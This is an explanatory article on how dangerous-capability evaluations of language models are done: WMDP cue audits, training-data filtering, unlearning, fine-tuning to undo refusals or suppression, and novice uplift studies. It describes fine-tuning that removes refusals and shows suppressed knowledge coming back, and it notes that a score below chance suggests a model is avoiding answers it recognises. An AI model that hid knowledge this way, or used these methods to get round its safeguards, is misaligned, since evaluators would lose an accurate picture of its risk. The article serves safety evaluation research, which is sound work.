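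To rule out a danger, an evaluator needs to know the highest score a model can reach, so a low score from a single prompt is weak reassurance. Refusals are a particular problem because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues also tested versions with further training to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). On one set of written biology questions, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it did better than the human experts on those questions, but it still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most of the tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

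Evaluators still have to remove cues and lucky guesses. If harmless models also score high, the test can't identify the dangerous ones.

### WMDP without the questions

The best-known public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each.

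O'Brien and colleagues wanted to use WMDP-Bio to test whether filtering a model's training data would keep it from learning dangerous biology. They first checked how often the correct answer could be guessed from the options alone. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then gave three open models the options without the questions, and set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

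The published percentages are enough to calculate how the same models did, still without the questions, on the 868 items that remained:

| Model | All 1,273 items | Remaining 868 items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% | 26.8% |

The audit therefore removed most of what these three models could guess. A different model might still find cues these three missed. Memorization probably doesn't explain the best score, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was released.

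The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of the same data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The weak filter was the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it kept documents that a classifier judged harmless. These are the models' scores with the questions shown:

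| Training data | All items | 405 guessable items | Remaining 868 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two groups imply 39.3% overall, so one of its three figures must be slightly off.)

The strongly filtered model scores 15 points above chance on the full test but less than 10 points above on the 868 items left after removing the guessable ones. The full test could therefore make the model appear to retain more knowledge than it does. But the guessable items hardly change the estimate of the filter's effect. Strong filtering removed 46% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy on the full test and 47% on the remaining items.

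Accuracy fell most on the guessable items, by 24 points. Removing biology texts doesn't stop a model from picking the longest option, so cues of that sort can't explain the drop. The guessable items must also have measured knowledge. This can happen when the right option is the only true statement on the list. In a physics test, a model could use knowledge of physics to pick "metals conduct heat well" over three false statements without seeing the question. It could also work out the missing question, as Balepur and colleagues found. Setting guessable items aside therefore removes some good questions, so an evaluator should report scores on both the guessable items and the rest.

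### Whether the filtered models were ignorant

The filter might also have lowered the scores by removing multiple-choice exercises along with the biology, which would have given the filtered models less practice with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples that contained none of the filtered terms. On the 868 items, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at just under 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain it.

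The researchers also used cloze scoring, which hides the other options from the model. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options and scored the other 1,076. The filtered models scored close to chance, which suggests that part of their remaining multiple-choice score came from comparing the options. But cloze scoring can also miss knowledge, so a score near chance is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge unless the unfiltered model does clearly better on the same questions.

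A stress test gave a similar result. When O'Brien and colleagues pushed the filtered models' internal states toward right answers, multiple-choice scores rose but cloze scores did not. They suspect the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when given a source. The filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A closed-book test therefore can't measure what a model could do with a search tool, although a person with the same tool could find the passage without the model.

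### Other doubts about WMDP

Researchers who test knowledge removal often train a model to forget a collection of texts released with WMDP. They expect its score on the WMDP questions to fall toward 25%, the score expected from guessing. This works only if the texts contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched the texts for words of at least seven letters from each right answer. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

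Many matches were coincidences. Hu and colleagues checked five matched cybersecurity questions and found that the texts taught something relevant to only one. In another, the shared word was "address", which referred to computer memory in the question and to network hardware in the text. They estimate that the texts teach something relevant to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Applying the one-in-five rate to the 46.1% of questions that matched gives 9%, but with only five examples the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third. The search would also miss any answer made up only of short words. The exact share is unknown, but forgetting these texts probably can't bring the cybersecurity score down to chance.

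Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found a different reason not to expect 25%. They judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions to be harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. A model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer these. Their model originally scored 58%, so they calculated a realistic floor of

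(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

If the model could answer all 20 harmless questions, the floor would be 37%. The paper's own method brought the score down to 37%, which could mean it removed all the dangerous knowledge or left some behind.

Answer length may be a cue in the cybersecurity part too, but the evidence is thin. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined 28 questions after removing knowledge from a model and then training it further. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy recovered and in one of the other seven. A difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence for WMDP-Bio is much stronger, because the 46% score for picking the longest option covers all 1,273 questions.

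### Suppressed answers and missing knowledge

Unlearning means further training a model to remove particular knowledge. A low score afterwards may show only that the model no longer answers correctly in the test's format. For example, a model could learn to pick wrong answers to four-option biology questions but still explain the same facts in a written answer.

Sondej and Yang found the opposite pattern. Some of their training objectives strongly prevented a model from producing an answer, but it could still recognize that answer in a multiple-choice question. Objectives that disrupted the model's internal states affected both abilities. Evaluators should therefore test removal with both written-answer and multiple-choice questions, and reword them. Scores far below chance can also suggest that the model still has the knowledge. A model that knows nothing should get about 25% on four-option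 questions if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, so a model that gets 10% is probably recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

Damage to the whole model can also lower the score. Hu and colleagues found that their method, which targets specific texts, lowered WMDP-Cyber scores by only about 3 to 5 points. They argue that methods with much larger effects also disrupt knowledge that did not come from those texts. Running a general test such as MMLU before and after applying a method helps reveal such damage.

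Further training is a stronger test because it can separate a suppressed fact from a missing one. If a model's scores recover substantially after training on material that doesn't contain the tested facts, the information was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the biology and were then trained to suppress it. At first, the suppressed models had slightly lower multiple-choice scores, which made suppression look like the better safeguard. Further training on harmless, unrelated material quickly undid the suppression but did not change the filtered models' scores.

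When the new material does overlap with what the model was supposed to forget, the evaluator needs a control, because any model would learn something from it. Hu and colleagues used a model that had never seen the removed facts, which were about fictional authors. The comparison can be written as

excess recovery = rise in the treated model − rise in the model that never saw the facts

After the further training, the average probability that each model gave to the right answers rose by 0.05 in the control, 0.15 with the paper's own unlearning method, and 0.47 and 0.67 with two older methods. Subtracting the control's rise leaves an excess recovery of 0.10, 0.42 and 0.62. Both older methods had brought the probability close to zero before the further training, so the ordinary test had made their unlearning look complete.

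This test also has limits. Failing to recover the knowledge doesn't prove it is gone, because a more determined effort might recover it. And evaluators of a large commercial model rarely have, for comparison, an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on the material.

### The formats developers use now

Some developers still use WMDP, but alongside harder tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the tests that informed its decision to publish a coding model's weights. Meta compared the model with ones that anyone could already download, reasoning that a model no more capable than these would add little risk. This comparison is less sensitive to cues than a fixed pass mark, because cues can raise every model's score, but it is still unfair if some models exploit them better.

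Meta also gave the models Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from competitions, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts:

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 |

The model with the highest WMDP-Cyber score solved the fewest challenges, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. A difference of four challenges could easily be due to chance, and all four models date from 2025. Still, nothing in the table suggests that WMDP-Cyber scores predict which models can carry out an attack.

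Newer biology tests often use multi-select questions, which list four to ten statements and ask the model to choose all the true ones. A model that marks each statement at random gets a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right 0.1% of the time. Evaluators usually give no credit unless the whole selection is right, which can hide partial knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets 66% of four-statement questions right but only 35% of ten-statement ones. Since understating knowledge is the more serious error, evaluators should also report how many individual statements the model judged correctly.

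Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for an open-weight model on three multi-select tests and one with written answers:

| Test | Questions | Format | Beam | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Multi-select | 48.5% | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | Multi-select | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Multi-select | 61% | 31% |
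| World-Class Biology | 96 | Written, graded with a rubric | 37.9% | 14% |

The expert scores give a baseline for these percentages. Virologists got 21.1%, for example, so 52% is a high score. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, though, the experts answered only questions matched to their specialties, so their scores and Beam's don't cover exactly the same questions.

For World-Class Biology, experts wrote a rubric for each question that lists what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors count against it. Three language models grade each answer, and the majority decides. Refusals also affect the score. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving out those refusals raises its score to 39.8%. However, models that refuse different questions are then scored on different sets of questions. In the three multi-select tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers without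 reporting them separately, so those scores could understate the model's knowledge.

Formatting can also make a model seem to know less than it does, as it did in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues. The instructions for the multi-select tests used a dollar sign in a placeholder, and some models copied it into their answers. The grading program treated these answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign. Meta had a similar problem with badly formatted multiple-choice answers and used a language model to extract them.

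Developers also run agentic tests, in which a model uses software tools to work through a task on a computer. In one Reflection AI test, Beam produced designs that a program then checked, and it passed in 23 of 28 completed attempts. Agentic tests come closer to measuring what a model can do, but this one had only ten different tasks. Reflection AI points out that passing the program's checks doesn't show that a design would work in a laboratory.

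### Novices with AI help

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. An uplift study measures this by comparing people with access to AI to people with only the internet. Two such studies came out in February 2026.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Ten people did most of the written and multiple-choice problems, so these results may depend heavily on a few individuals.

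The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The novices had access to the knowledge but did not always get it out of the model, or trust it when they did. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps an inexperienced user.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, was an exception, with assisted novices scoring 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But some participants found questions from this exam posted online, which could also have raised their scores. AI made no clear difference on a virology design task for which both groups of novices received the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's help on such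 a task may come from finding the right source.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent a virology workflow. The main measure was whether participants finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

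There were only nine successes in total, too few to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, again with a wide range (0.74 to 2.62). The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The most reasonable reading is that AI gave a modest benefit of uncertain size.

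Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, so the small benefit shows that a model can score well and still give little practical help. Benchmark questions state a problem clearly and require only an answer, while the participants had to work out what to ask, choose materials and carry out each step by hand. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made errors in a task that required analyzing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

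Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, and by then newer versions of the models they tested had been released. Developers so still need quick knowledge tests to decide which models need closer study. A low score helps with that decision only if the evaluator seriously tried to get a higher one.
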